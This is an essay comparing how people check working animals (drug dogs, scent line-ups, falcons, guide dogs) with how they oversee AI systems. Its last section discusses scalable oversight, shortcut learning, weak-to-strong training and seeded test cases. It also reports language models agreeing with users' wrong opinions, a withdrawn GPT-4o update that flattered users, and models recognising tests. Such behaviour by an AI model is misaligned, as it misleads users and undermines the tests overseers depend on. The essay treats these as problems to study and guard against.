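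Kagan is right that controlled tests are the better way to find out whether a dog can tell drugs from other smells. But a judge deciding on probable cause also needs to know how likely a search is to find something. The find rate gives at least a rough estimate of this, which a test with planted drugs cannot, and drugs the dog misses hardly matter for this purpose. Residual odour does not distort the estimate. If half of all alerts are responses to drugs that have gone, half of the searches will find no drugs, however good the dog is. The Court answered that a well-trained dog's alert still makes it fairly probable that police will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime, as they did in Harris's truck. It did not say what find rate would be too low.

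The tests in this case were also seriously flawed, because Wheetley himself hid the drugs in the weekly exercises and chose which vehicles or buildings to leave empty. The logs showed that Aldo always found the drugs, but a dog that followed its handler's cues could have earned the same record. Harris objected to the lack of blind testing in his Supreme Court brief. This was probably his best argument, but by then it was too late to raise it.

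The Court also assumed that police have a strong incentive to train accurate dogs, because inaccurate ones waste officers' time. That is partly true, but an officer who already wants to search a car benefits from any alert, accurate or not. Judges mostly hear about alerts that led to evidence, because someone whom police search and release without charge has no trial at which to contest the alert.

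### Justice Souter's dissent

Eight years earlier, in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court had considered whether police need any suspicion before having a dog sniff a car. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper was writing a warning, a colleague led a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, where the officers found marijuana, and a court sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison.

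The majority held that the sniff needed no justification beyond the lawful traffic stop. It reasoned that a sniff by a well-trained dog reveals only whether someone has illegal drugs, and that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in hiding those. When Caballes objected that dogs make mistakes, the majority answered that the record contained no evidence of this, and that a mistaken alert does not itself reveal any legitimate private information.

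In his dissent, Justice David Souter wrote, "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction." He pointed to errors by handlers and dogs, and to the traces of cocaine on much of the money in circulation. Illinois had cited a study to show that dogs were generally reliable, but in that study's artificial tests the dogs gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. Souter concluded that the sniff was itself a search and that the police lacked sufficient grounds for it.

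A commentary on FindLaw calls his argument irrelevant because the majority's reasoning depended on the kind of information an alert conveys, which a dog's error rate does not change. That is a fair reply if we consider the sniff on its own, but in practice police open the car after a mistaken alert and see whatever private things are inside.

The two decisions are also in tension. In *Caballes*, the Court treated a sniff as harmless to privacy because it reveals only drugs that are present. In *Harris*, it said that a good dog should alert to the smell of drugs even after they have gone. If so, an alert may reveal only that someone once had drugs, or sat next to a person who did. The residual odour argument that defended Aldo's record therefore weakens the reason *Caballes* gave for allowing the sniff.

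### Scent line-ups

Police have also used dogs to identify suspects. In a scent line-up, the dog smells an object from the crime scene and then a row of scent samples, one from the suspect and the others from decoys, who have no connection to the crime. If the dog alerts at the suspect's sample, police take this as evidence that both scents came from the same person. They can't check the result as they would check a drug dog's alert, by searching the car, because they are still trying to find out whether the suspect was at the scene. A conviction doesn't confirm the match either if the jury relied on the dog.

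Ferry, Ensminger and colleagues (2019), in *Scent lineups compared across eleven countries*, found large differences in procedure, including how many of the people involved must not know the position of the suspect's scent. Polish police choose decoys of the same sex and ethnic group as the suspect and within five years of the same age. They use separate jars for each dog, and the dog must not have smelled the decoys before. The United States has no standard procedure. Handlers there often reused decoys, and in one case someone had stored all the decoy scents in the same duffel bag. If a dog has smelled every decoy before, the suspect's scent may stand out because it is new. The same may have happened with the cancer samples for the Labrador trained on prostate cancer.

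Keith Pikett, a sheriff's deputy in Texas, ran scent line-ups with his bloodhounds for police across the state. In the investigation of the 2004 murder of Murray Burr, a school janitor, Pikett had three dogs smell scent from the clothes Burr was wearing when he died, and then samples from six suspects. According to Law Officer, the scent pads were in unsterilised coffee cans about ten steps apart in a field or car park, and Pikett said he had developed the method in his spare time. He testified that the dogs had matched Burr's clothes to Richard Winfrey and two of his children, Megan and Richard Jr.

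Any contamination of the cans or cue from the handler could have misled all three dogs, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent matches would have been. An appeals court took the match as direct evidence that Winfrey had touched Burr's clothing, but even a correct match would not show when or how his scent got there, and the two men were neighbours. The Innocence Project's *Texas Murder Conviction Thrown Out, Dog-Scent Evidence Ruled Insufficient* reports that a bloody fingerprint, a bloody shoeprint and a DNA profile from the scene did not match Winfrey.

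Juries convicted Winfrey and Megan. Richard Jr., the only one whose defence strongly attacked Pikett's methods, was acquitted after the jury had deliberated for 13 minutes. In 2010 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals overturned the father's conviction and ruled that a scent line-up is not enough to convict someone on its own or as the main evidence, but it did not ban line-ups. Cochran explains in a concurring opinion, *Richard Lynn Winfrey v. The State of Texas* (2010), that Winfrey's lawyers had not objected to Pikett's testimony at the trial, so the court was not asked to decide whether a jury should hear such evidence at all. Megan stayed in prison until the same court acquitted her in February 2013 (Texas Tribune, *Acquittal Issued in Murder Case Based Largely on Scent Lineups*, 2013).

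Pikett's dogs had been wrong about others. They identified Calvin Miller as the culprit in a 2009 rape and robbery, but DNA evidence later cleared him. Two men sued the city of Houston after police wrongly charged them with a triple murder based on the dogs' alerts, according to the Texas Tribune.

Dogs can match human scents much better than these cases suggest. In the controlled experiments in *Rigorous Training of Dogs Leads to High Accuracy in Human Scent Matching-To-Sample*, dogs alerted to the right person's scent 85% of the time and never to anyone else's. They did better when both samples were of the same kind, for example two taken directly from the body. Police usually have to compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from the suspect's body, which is harder. The experiments show what careful training can achieve, but they don't show that a handler's test with coffee cans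 in a car park was reliable.

Courts corrected some of Pikett's mistakes because other evidence, such as DNA, happened to exist. Nobody knows how many more he made. The Texas blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) noted that no one had ever systematically reviewed his cases to see how many convictions depended mainly on his dogs.

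## Animals that act on what they sense: falcons, eagles and guide dogs

After a detection dog alerts, people take the next step, such as digging, opening the suitcase or sending the sample to a laboratory. A falcon acts on what it sees and chases the grouse. It sees far better than any person, and once it is in the air it can leave for good. The falconer usually sees the result within minutes, so the accuracy of the bird's eyesight matters less than whether it will hunt where the falconer wants and then come back.

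### Training a bird that is free to leave

Falconers therefore give a hawk its freedom in steps. Michell (1900), in *The Art and Practice of Hawking*, describes the steps for a peregrine falcon caught in the wild. The first is manning, which means getting the bird used to people. The falconer carries the hawk on a gloved fist for hours at a time and feeds it there, at first with a hood over its eyes, then by candlelight and finally in daylight. Michell also kept new hawks awake through the first night, though many falconers of his day thought this unnecessary.

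Michell considers a hawk that eats calmly indoors at most half tamed, because it may still panic outside. The falconer next carries it past people, horses and dogs, and backs away whenever it shows alarm. This training, called manning, tests whether fear will drive the bird off, but it can't test whether the bird would choose to return, because the bird is leashed to the glove throughout.

A hawk comes back for food. The Ohio Falconry Association's *Basic Training* puts careful weight management first among the methods falconers use today. A hawk that has eaten its fill has little reason to return, and a starved one is too weak to hunt well. Michell calls a thin hawk a disgrace to its trainer and prefers to sharpen the bird's appetite by serving a meal an hour or so late. Controlling a hawk's weight affects how much it wants to return, but the hawk still has to learn where to go.

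The hawk first learns to come to the falconer's glove over very short distances. The falconer holds out meat so that the hawk has to step an inch or two to the glove, then jump, then fly. Most falcons also learn to come to a lure, an imitation of their prey with meat tied to it, which the falconer swings in the air. The hawk then makes longer flights on a light line called a creance. Michell lengthened the line from a few feet to at least a hundred yards. The Modern Apprentice, a falconry website, says ten yards is enough for most training, but that many falconers recommend 50 for the last check before free flight.

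A falconer can use a creance, a long training line, to find out whether a hawk comes when called without losing it if it doesn't. Michell thought a hawk on a light enough line might never notice the line. If so, the hawk's behaviour is a fair guide to what it will do without one. A hawk that has felt the line stop it may come back only because it has learned it can't get away.

A few successful flights prove little, as in a certification test, but falconers can easily repeat the exercise many times. The bigger weakness is that the hawk is always hungry on these flights and has nothing to chase.

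The first free flight is an easy test too. Michell advised making sure nobody would interrupt and waiting until past noon if the hawk normally ate at eleven. Harder tests come when the hawk starts to hunt. Some trainers release a captive bird for it to chase, but a hawk that sees the trainer throw the bird into the air may learn to expect easy prey and later refuse wild birds. Michell disliked using captive birds at all, but he advised trainers who did to hide the bird in a hole under a board and pull the board away with a string, so that the hawk would take it for a wild one.

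Falconers use a different order for hawks taken young from the nest, letting them fly loose while they still depend on food that people put out, and catching them once they can kill for themselves. Nobody can watch every flight, so the falconer has to judge from missed meals whether a hawk has begun to kill. A hawk that stays away for a whole day has almost certainly eaten elsewhere, but a strong female may have stolen her brother's kill, and the falconer would then confine the wrong bird. Michell's safest solution was to catch the whole brood as soon as one of them had clearly begun to kill.

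### Kills and lost hawks

Falconers can easily see a kill, but the number of kills can mislead them about how good a hawk is. Jubilee, one of Michell's merlins (small falcons), caught 106 larks in one season. Jubilee's sister Queen caught 95 and another merlin, Eva, only about 65, yet Michell thought Queen was better than Jubilee and Eva was probably better than either. Some larks stay near the ground and are easy to catch, while others climb in circles until they are almost out of sight. Michell therefore recorded how each lark had flown as well as whether the hawk caught it. If a hawk chased a lark out of sight and did not return to the lure, he was almost sure it had killed the lark, but he left that flight out of the totals.

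Hawks can also learn shortcuts to a kill. Some merlins learned to follow a lark lazily until it dropped into cover and then pounce on it there. Michell thought this sometimes began when two merlins flew together and the slower one seized a lark that its partner had worn out. He considered the habit difficult or even impossible to cure completely.

Sooner or later a falconer loses a hawk. Michell blamed many losses on carelessness, such as letting a hawk escape with its leash still attached. The leash can catch on a branch and leave the bird hanging. In other cases the hawk killed out of sight and ate its fill. Because it was no longer hungry, it might ignore the lure until the next day, even if it had come every time in training.

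Lost hawks sometimes turned out to be better hunters than their owners had thought. A falcon that had persistently refused to chase rooks might catch the first one it could after a day without food, then refuse them again once it was back in captivity. It had hunted poorly because it lacked motivation. The best hawks were also the most likely to get lost, according to Michell, and they could feed themselves while away.

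He found it hard to predict how much of its training a lost hawk would keep. One falcon was nearly as tame after more than twenty weeks loose as on the day it was lost, but another hawk became so wild in a week that retraining it took almost as long as training a new one. Hawks that had lived wild before their capture generally needed more retraining than those taken from the nest.

Falconers now attach a small radio transmitter to a hawk's leg, tail or back, as The Modern Apprentice's *Telemetry* explains, and some newer trackers also use GPS. A transmitter makes the bird much easier to find, so the falconer can fly it with less fear of losing it. But it doesn't let the falconer control the bird, which still has to be hungry enough to come down.

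### The shrike at Valkenswaard

Falconers also needed help spotting wild hawks. At Valkenswaard, in the south of the Netherlands, trappers caught migrating peregrines from a turf hut every autumn. Hawks high in the sky were too far away for them to notice, so they tethered a shrike, a small bird that is afraid of hawks, to a turf table outside. They gave it scraps of meat and a tiny shelter.

Michell writes that when a hawk approached, the shrike became restless and kept glancing towards it. As the hawk came nearer, the shrike grew more agitated, then cried out and ran for its shelter. Meanwhile, the trapper opened a small window in the hut and searched that part of the sky with a field glass. If he saw a peregrine, he pulled long lines to make a tethered pigeon flutter, and eventually drew the hawk into a net.

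The shrike's own fear made it watch the sky, so nobody had to train it or reward it for a correct warning. Its behaviour also showed the hawk's direction and rough distance, which is more than a detection dog conveys by sitting down. But the shrike feared hawks in general and the trapper mainly wanted peregrines, so he needed the field glass to tell which kind was coming. A false alarm only made him look up for nothing, but he would probably never know if the shrike missed a hawk.

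Michell used wild birds in a similar way when searching for a lost hawk. Rooks may whirl about and scream when a hawk is near, and crows and magpies sit in a treetop and peer down at a hawk that is eating. These signs are much less reliable than the shrike's, since many other things disturb rooks, so Michell advised going to look every time.

### Eagles that did not always attack

The Dutch police tried to use eagles' eyesight and speed against drones that might endanger the public, for instance near airports. They bought the birds as chicks and had a company called Guard From Above train them. After tests in 2015, the police announced in 2016 that they were putting the eagles into service. By December 2017 they had ended the programme, according to AFP's *Dutch police ground drone-fighting eagles* (2017).

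The eagles seem to have been physically capable of catching drones. Air & Space Magazine's *Attack of the Drone-Snatching Eagles* reports that eagles can spot a drone-sized object from up to two miles away and carry up to four pounds, more than most consumer drones weigh. But they did not always do what they were trained to do. Engadget's *Dutch police retire drone-catching eagles* (2017) also reports fears of worse lapses in the confusion of a real incident.

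The police, then, lacked control. Falconers tolerate a good deal of refusal from their birds. Michell's merlin Princess passed up eight larks on her first day of hunting before she chased the ninth in earnest, and he lost only some larks. But if an eagle ignores a drone near an airport, the police may not have time to send up another eagle.

The police ended the programme partly because of poor control over the eagles, but also because there was little demand for them and keeping them cost more than expected. An eagle needs food and practice whether or not any drones appear. The closure therefore doesn't show that eagles could never become reliable enough.

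### Vultures that would not search

A German police project had problems with both the control and the ability of its birds. Rainer Herrmann, a police commissioner in Hanover, wanted turkey vultures to find the bodies of missing people, an idea he got from a nature film (Paterson, 2011, *Crime-fighting vultures?*). Turkey vultures can supposedly detect a dead mouse from more than 1,000 metres away, and they can fly over ground that is difficult for dogs. Herrmann planned to fit them with tracking devices and follow them in police cars. There were 30 to 40 requests for the birds.

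The birds were a vulture named Sherlock, who lived at a bird park in Walsrode, and two younger vultures meant to learn from him. Fröhlingsdorf (2011), in *Bird-Brained Idea?*, reports that after years of training Sherlock could find a burial shroud, but he searched on foot, hopping around a patch of grass of about 20 square metres. He had never searched outside the park, because his trainer expected him to hide in the woods or bolt. The young vultures mostly fought each other. The park also had too few staff to give the birds the several hours of attention they were supposed to get each day.

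We can learn little about Sherlock's sense of smell even from the successful searches, because a yellow plastic cup marked the shroud and he could have been looking for the cup. His trainers could have tested this by hiding the shroud without a cup and putting out a cup without a shroud, but tests on such a small plot would still not have shown whether he could find a body from the air.

Sherlock also had trouble telling dead people from dead animals, so better control would not have been enough. If a wood contained one human body and 49 animal carcasses, and a vulture treated them all alike, only one of its 50 finds would be the body. Herrmann had chosen the birds for the range of their senses, but the job also required them to recognise human bodies and ignore other carrion. By July 2011 politicians were questioning the cost, though the police had not yet said the project was over.

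### Teaching a guide dog to refuse

A falconer wants a bird to come when called. Guide dogs must also obey, except when a command would endanger the handler. The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school founded in 1929, called this exception "intelligent disobedience". *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) reconstructs the school's early methods from lectures by its head trainer, Jack Humphrey. The lectures describe how training was supposed to work, which may differ from what instructors did every day.

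Humphrey's main concern was that a sighted instructor would do the dog's work for it. An instructor who sees a kerb tends to slow down slightly, and the dog can learn to stop when it feels the change through the harness. Such a dog would walk straight over a kerb with a blind handler, who doesn't know when to slow down. To learn what a blind handler would do, new instructors wore a blindfold day and night for a month. After that they had to behave as if they still couldn't see. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor stumbled over it, and if the dog passed too close to a pedestrian, the instructor walked into the pedestrian.

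The dog also had to move first. After saying "Forward", the instructor waited for the dog to pull on the harness. A dog that started only when the person did was unsafe, because a blind person could not know when it was safe to start. When the new handler took over, the instructor stopped speaking to the dog and stood where the handler blocked the dog's view of him. Otherwise the dog might keep taking cues from the instructor while appearing to work for the handler.

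Schools teach a guide dog to refuse unsafe commands only after it has learned to walk in harness, stop at kerbs and avoid obstacles. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes a method in which trainers arrange a hazard, such as a reversing car or a sudden drop in the pavement, and the handler tells the dog to proceed. The dog earns praise and a reward for disobeying. A few decades ago, trainers used aversives (things the dog dislikes), according to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*.

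Handlers have to keep practising afterwards. *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from the American guide dog school Pilot Dogs, recommends an exercise for most walks. At a quiet side road, the handler waits until a car is about to pass close in front and then says "Forward". If the dog stays still, the handler praises it. If it starts to move, the handler holds it back and says "No, watch!" The handler knows the right answer, as with the seeded samples that APOPO's rats sniffed, and so can safely reward it.

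The exercise could teach a dog to wait for a hand signal instead of watching for cars. Handlers normally give this signal with the command "Forward", but they leave it out here because a driver who saw it might stop. The handler could check by sometimes saying "Forward" without the signal when the road is clear, since a dog that is watching for cars should then go.

Practice can also make a dog too cautious. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to stop practising for a few days if the dog begins to "stick" at kerbs. But if a handler habitually steps out while giving the command, or pushes the dog forward with the harness, the dog learns that the handler wants instant obedience and may stop checking for traffic. The exercise covers only cars in the near lane, because testing the dog on the far lane would mean walking into the road in front of a car.

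### Telling a refusal from an error

When a guide dog stops, its blind handler has to find out why. The dog may have seen a car or a hole, or it may have smelled food.

Schools train guide dogs to make it easy for the handler to check why they have stopped at an obstacle. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* explains that when something blocks the whole path, the dog leads the handler right up to it so that the handler can touch and identify it. The handler then decides which way to turn. On roads without pavements, Pilot Dogs prefers a new dog to stop in front of a parked car instead of steering round it (*Working Without Sidewalks*, 2023). The handler then knows that the dog is leaving the edge of the road for a reason, and can listen for traffic before stepping out.

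Handlers can often feel through the harness that a guide dog is distracted. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Managing Your Guide Dog* lists sudden turns, lunges, surging pulls, constant looking to the side and sudden stops as signs. But a sudden stop is also one of the things a good dog does when a car appears. Mild distraction is harder still to recognise, though handlers get better at it as they come to know the dog.

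Traffic is the hardest case because handlers can't touch a moving car to confirm it is there. They can listen, but Pilot Dogs notes that cars are getting quieter. Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers to praise the dog as soon as it reacts to traffic, and warns that the dog may judge the situation differently than they do. Handlers will therefore sometimes reward a dog for stopping when there was no danger. That is a reasonable risk because a needless stop at the kerb takes only a few seconds, while a missed car could kill them both.

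### Why the refusals are few

Handlers value these refusals highly. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues interviewed 63 British guide dog owners by telephone for *She's a dog at the end of the day* (2017). When asked for behaviour that had exceeded their expectations, owners praised safe behaviour in traffic more than anything else. One owner had twice told the dog to go forward on a main road, and it had refused because a car was signalling to turn. Other owners found their dogs unpredictable in traffic and attributed this to fear, distraction or being close to home. The interviews don't show how often the dogs were right, because owners may never learn that a stop was needless or that a car narrowly missed them.

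The same owners wanted obedient dogs. Some complained that their dogs were overconfident, including one whose dog decided for itself where they were going. The handler knows the destination, and a dog that picks the route can easily take them somewhere else. But the dog can see an approaching car or the edge of a railway platform that the handler cannot, so schools teach it to overrule the handler in those situations.

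A dog's general obedience also makes its refusals more informative. Suppose a handler says "Forward" at 10,000 kerbs, and at 50 of them there is a dangerous car the handler hasn't noticed. A dog that refuses at 90% of the dangerous kerbs and 2% of the safe ones will refuse 45 times when there is danger and 199 times when there isn't. Almost one refusal in five is then justified, and the handler would be wise to wait each time. If the dog also ignored 20% of commands at safe kerbs because it was distracted or stubborn, only about one refusal in 50 would be justified. The handler would soon get used to insisting, and might do so when there was a dangerous car.

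Even the more obedient dog in this example walks out in front of five cars. Pilot Dogs warns that nobody can guarantee a correct response, because dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are. The school therefore has the handler decide when to cross, by listening to traffic and learning how the junction works. The dog's job is to react if a car threatens them anyway.

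## What carries over to AI that outperforms its overseers

Several writers have compared AI systems with working animals, but seldom to work out how people should check those systems. In *The New Breed*, Kate Darling (2022) proposes animals as a model for robots. She thinks comparing robots with humans makes people assume that robots will replace human workers and friends. People have instead used animals for jobs that humans could not do alone, partly because animals perceive the world differently. Dolphins, for example, have been used to find underwater mines. Darling acknowledges that animals, unlike robots, can feel, and she thought they coped with surprises more easily than any machine.

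Lawyers came closer to the handler's problem, because courts must decide whether to believe sources whose workings they can't examine. In *Machine learning, automated suspicion algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), Michael Rich considered programs that learn from data to predict who is committing a crime. He first compared them with police profiles, which list traits thought typical of, for example, drug couriers. A judge can check an officer's reasoning from a profile, but often nobody can explain why an algorithm picked someone out, so a judge who insisted on a logical explanation might reject accurate predictions. Rich also found the comparison with police informants unhelpful. He preferred the comparison with drug dogs, since both dogs and algorithms turn known inputs into an output by an uncertain process, but he considered it imperfect too.

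If judges treat an algorithm like a drug dog, *Florida v. Harris* suggests that they should look at how it performed in controlled tests. They would also need to ask who chose the test cases, a question Harris's lawyer did not raise in time.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth proposed other safeguards. Defendants could run a program on different inputs before trial, or see its earlier outputs as well as the one used against them. The article mentions dogs only briefly, but Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with information from animals as evidence whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. She does not equate the two, and told a podcast from BTLJ, a technology law journal, that the sources she has in mind differ even from animals.

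*Beyond Cross-Examination* describes a fire investigation dog's alert as a possible mixture of the dog's judgement, its training and its handler's signals. An AI system's answer similarly depends on the model, its training data and how the user asked the question. Dog handlers have procedures for telling these influences apart, and several of those procedures also work for AI.

### Models that know more than their supervisors

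Ajeya Cotra (2021) described the AI version of the problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as her example. GPT-3 had processed so much text about illness that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone asked it a medical question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Falconers saw a similar gap between ability and performance in the falcon that caught rooks only after it had got lost.

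Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. She asked how people who know less than the model can get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they have got it.

These questions are easier for some tasks than for others. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so the program can learn from the result and people can see how well it plays. Cotra was more interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, for which nobody can write a simple scoring rule.

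She proposed a test design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In one of her examples, expert programmers first train a model to write short pieces of code. People who can't program then try to train it equally well, using any method that doesn't depend on expertise, such as splitting the problem into small parts or having other models explain the code. The experts' version is the standard for judging the result. In another example, the supervisors speak only one of the two languages that the model translates between.

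A reader insisted that the experts must not help with the second round of training, and Cotra agreed that this should be a major goal. If they did help, their hints might make the method seem to work when it doesn't, just as a guide dog may seem to stop at kerbs when its sighted instructor is the one slowing down.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with encouraging early results. People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone.

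The reader who wanted the experts kept out also doubted that the approach would work well on harder tasks, because people would reward whatever looked good to them. He compared the supervisors to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. An owner who knows no law usually gets a worse contract than one who does, and nobody has found a good solution in centuries of practice. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem but thought that trying sandwiching could lead to progress on it.

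Sandwiching also stops working when the model is better than every available expert. Cotra was very unsure what to do then, but thought methods that had worked in sandwiching tests had a good chance of continuing to work. Dog handlers have always been in this position, since no human expert can smell buried TNT, so they test the dog by burying the TNT themselves. For some AI tasks, people can likewise create a case whose answer they know, even if they could not have found that answer unaided.

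### What image models were looking at

Clever Hans's name entered AI research through work on image models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that recognised horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in the corner, and the program had learned to identify horses by the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program classified the picture as a horse.

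Medical models can make the same kind of mistake. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection that included COVID-19 patients. The team trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on many medical images. The classifier's accuracy on infected people and its accuracy on uninfected people averaged 88.6%.

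The classifier got every NIH image right, but in the public collection it had a false alert rate of 40%. Its hit rate there must have been about 90%, since its accuracies on positive and negative images averaged 75.2%. An overall score can hide this weakness because a classifier can get the NIH images right just by recognising where they came from. Some of the early COVID-19 dogs could have used a similar shortcut, because staff handled the positive samples differently from the negative ones.

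Kauffmann and colleagues then examined why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays of infected people as similar. They used a technique that divides the model's similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. Much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. Handlers have no such technique for a dog, so they can only use its behaviour to infer what it is responding to.

The researchers also used a control that dog trainers would recognise. They suspected that CLIP, a general image model, identified garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. They added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that the logo no longer distinguished one kind from another, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop is modest, so CLIP must also have been using other features.

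A change in how the data are prepared can do more damage. Another program looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product's picture with pictures of sound ones. It missed 4% of the defective products at first, but 26% after Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. The new method removed some fine-grained noise that the program had been partly relying on. The dogs at Helsinki airport failed in a similar way when the virus changed, but there people at least knew that a new variant had arrived. Factory staff might not think to retest their program after improving the pictures.

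Researchers can sometimes remove the part of a model that responds to an irrelevant cue. Kauffmann's team, for example, removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. This is far more precise than Major Cawthorne's surgery on mine dogs.

### Hiding the user's opinion

Language models can respond to what the user seems to believe, much as dogs respond to their handlers. Sharma and colleagues measured this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by asking AI assistants factual questions, sometimes adding that the user thought a particular wrong answer was correct but was not sure. Adding this reduced accuracy by up to 27%, depending on the model.

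Training can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other training signals that had kept the tendency in check. The update had done well on the usual tests, but none specifically measured excessive agreement. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

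Blinding, the handler's remedy for cueing, is easier with AI than with dogs. A user can ask the same question in three new conversations, giving no opinion in the first, an opinion in the second and the opposite opinion in the third. If the answer follows the opinion, the user has probably cued the model. Unlike a dog, which remembers earlier searches, a model can start each conversation afresh if its memory feature is turned off. The question's wording must also be neutral, because "Why is this shadow a tumour?" gives away the user's view.

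Blinding matters most when people treat the model's agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor's first opinion is right 70% of the time. A model that does not know the opinion agrees with it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 5% of those where it is wrong. When the two agree, the doctor is right about 97% of the time:

0.7 × 0.80 / (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

Now suppose the doctor states the opinion first, and the model's agreement rises to 95% when the doctor is right and 30% when the doctor is wrong. Agreement is then weaker evidence that the doctor is right, raising the chance only from 70% to 88%.

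A model should not ignore everything a user tells it. A doctor's opinion may reflect examination findings the model was not given, and the model may be right to change its answer. The doctor can get both an independent answer and an informed one by recording the model's answer before sharing the opinion and the reasons for it. A handler similarly calls the alert before opening the folded paper that gives the target's location.

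### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

APOPO's tuberculosis rats learned from technicians who missed many infections, yet they found some that the technicians had missed. Burns and colleagues tested whether AI models could do something similar in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label a set of examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

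gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on correct ones, then training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

That is about what happened when the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when they adjusted the training to let it make confident predictions that contradicted its labels. GPT-4 presumably already had much of the ability it needed, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do.

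Simple training did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, recovering only about 10% of the gap. This task is closer to the fuzzy ones that interested Cotra.

Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model might learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. This is most likely when the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can detect. The rats' training had a similar problem, because the technicians mostly found heavily infected samples, and rats trained on those were worse at finding lightly infected ones. Human supervisors of an AI system may also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and the model could then learn to sound confident instead of being right.

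Later work suggests the supervisor and the model should not be too alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that strong models gained more from a weak model's labels when the two differed more in which answers they got right. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their capabilities improved. If leading models make similar mistakes, agreement among them may be weak evidence, as it was among the rats.

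Developers can avoid the supervisor's mistakes by rewarding a model only when they can check the answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model this way, using mathematics problems with known answers and code that a computer could test. APOPO feeds its rats on the same principle. Both trainers hope that what the model or rat learns from checked cases will also work on unchecked ones.

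### Two hundred scans with known answers

People can also use cases with known answers to measure how well an AI system is working after they have started to rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to screen 10,000 scans for a disease. The staff secretly mix in another 200 scans from patients known to have it, and the system flags 180 of those 200.

The estimated hit rate is 180/200, or 90%, but the true rate for scans like these could be somewhat different because the sample is limited. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. With 18 hits on 20 seeded scans, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would widen to about 70% to 97%.

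This estimate helps with the hardest part of the mine clearance problem, which is interpreting the absence of an alert. Suppose the system also flags 500 of the 10,000 ordinary scans, and doctors confirm the disease in 90 of those patients, giving a predictive value of 18%. If those 90 are 90% of all the cases, there are about 100 in total, and the system has missed about ten, or roughly one in every 950 scans it did not flag. The hospital can estimate this without having anyone re-read the other 9,500 scans.

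The calculation assumes that the seeded cases are as hard to detect as the real ones, but they may well be easier. The seeded cases have already been diagnosed, and doctors are more likely to have diagnosed the obvious ones. Suppose half of the real cases are faint, and the system finds 90% of the obvious ones but only 50% of the faint ones. Its hit rate on real cases is then 70%, and the 90 confirmed cases imply that it has missed about 39. The table shows how the estimate changes with the hit rate.

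| Hit rate on real cases | Total cases implied by 90 confirmed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (top of the interval) | 97 | 7 |
| 90% (the estimate) | 100 | 10 |
| 85% (bottom of the interval) | 106 | 16 |
| 70% (half of the cases are faint) | 129 | 39 |

The value in the last row is well outside the confidence interval, which accounts only for random variation in sampling cases like the seeded ones. Using 2,000 obvious scans instead of 200 would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered on the wrong value.

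The hospital could test the assumption by having experts re-read a random sample of the unflagged scans, but this takes a lot of work when the disease is rare. A sample of 1,000 scans would contain about one missed case if the system had missed ten in total, and about four if it had missed 39. Chance could easily hide that difference. Following up the patients, as the researchers in Bagamoyo did, may be more practical, because symptoms will reveal some of the missed cases.

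The hospital would also do better to seed varied scans than the ones easiest to obtain. It could include cases that doctors first overlooked and diagnosed only later. The seeded scans should come from the same machines as the others and carry the same kinds of markings, or the system may respond to differences in these instead of to the disease. Some language models can recognise that they are being tested, which would be a more serious problem. The staff should also seed some healthy scans, since they cannot measure the false alert rate from the 200 diseased ones.

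### Checking the answer itself

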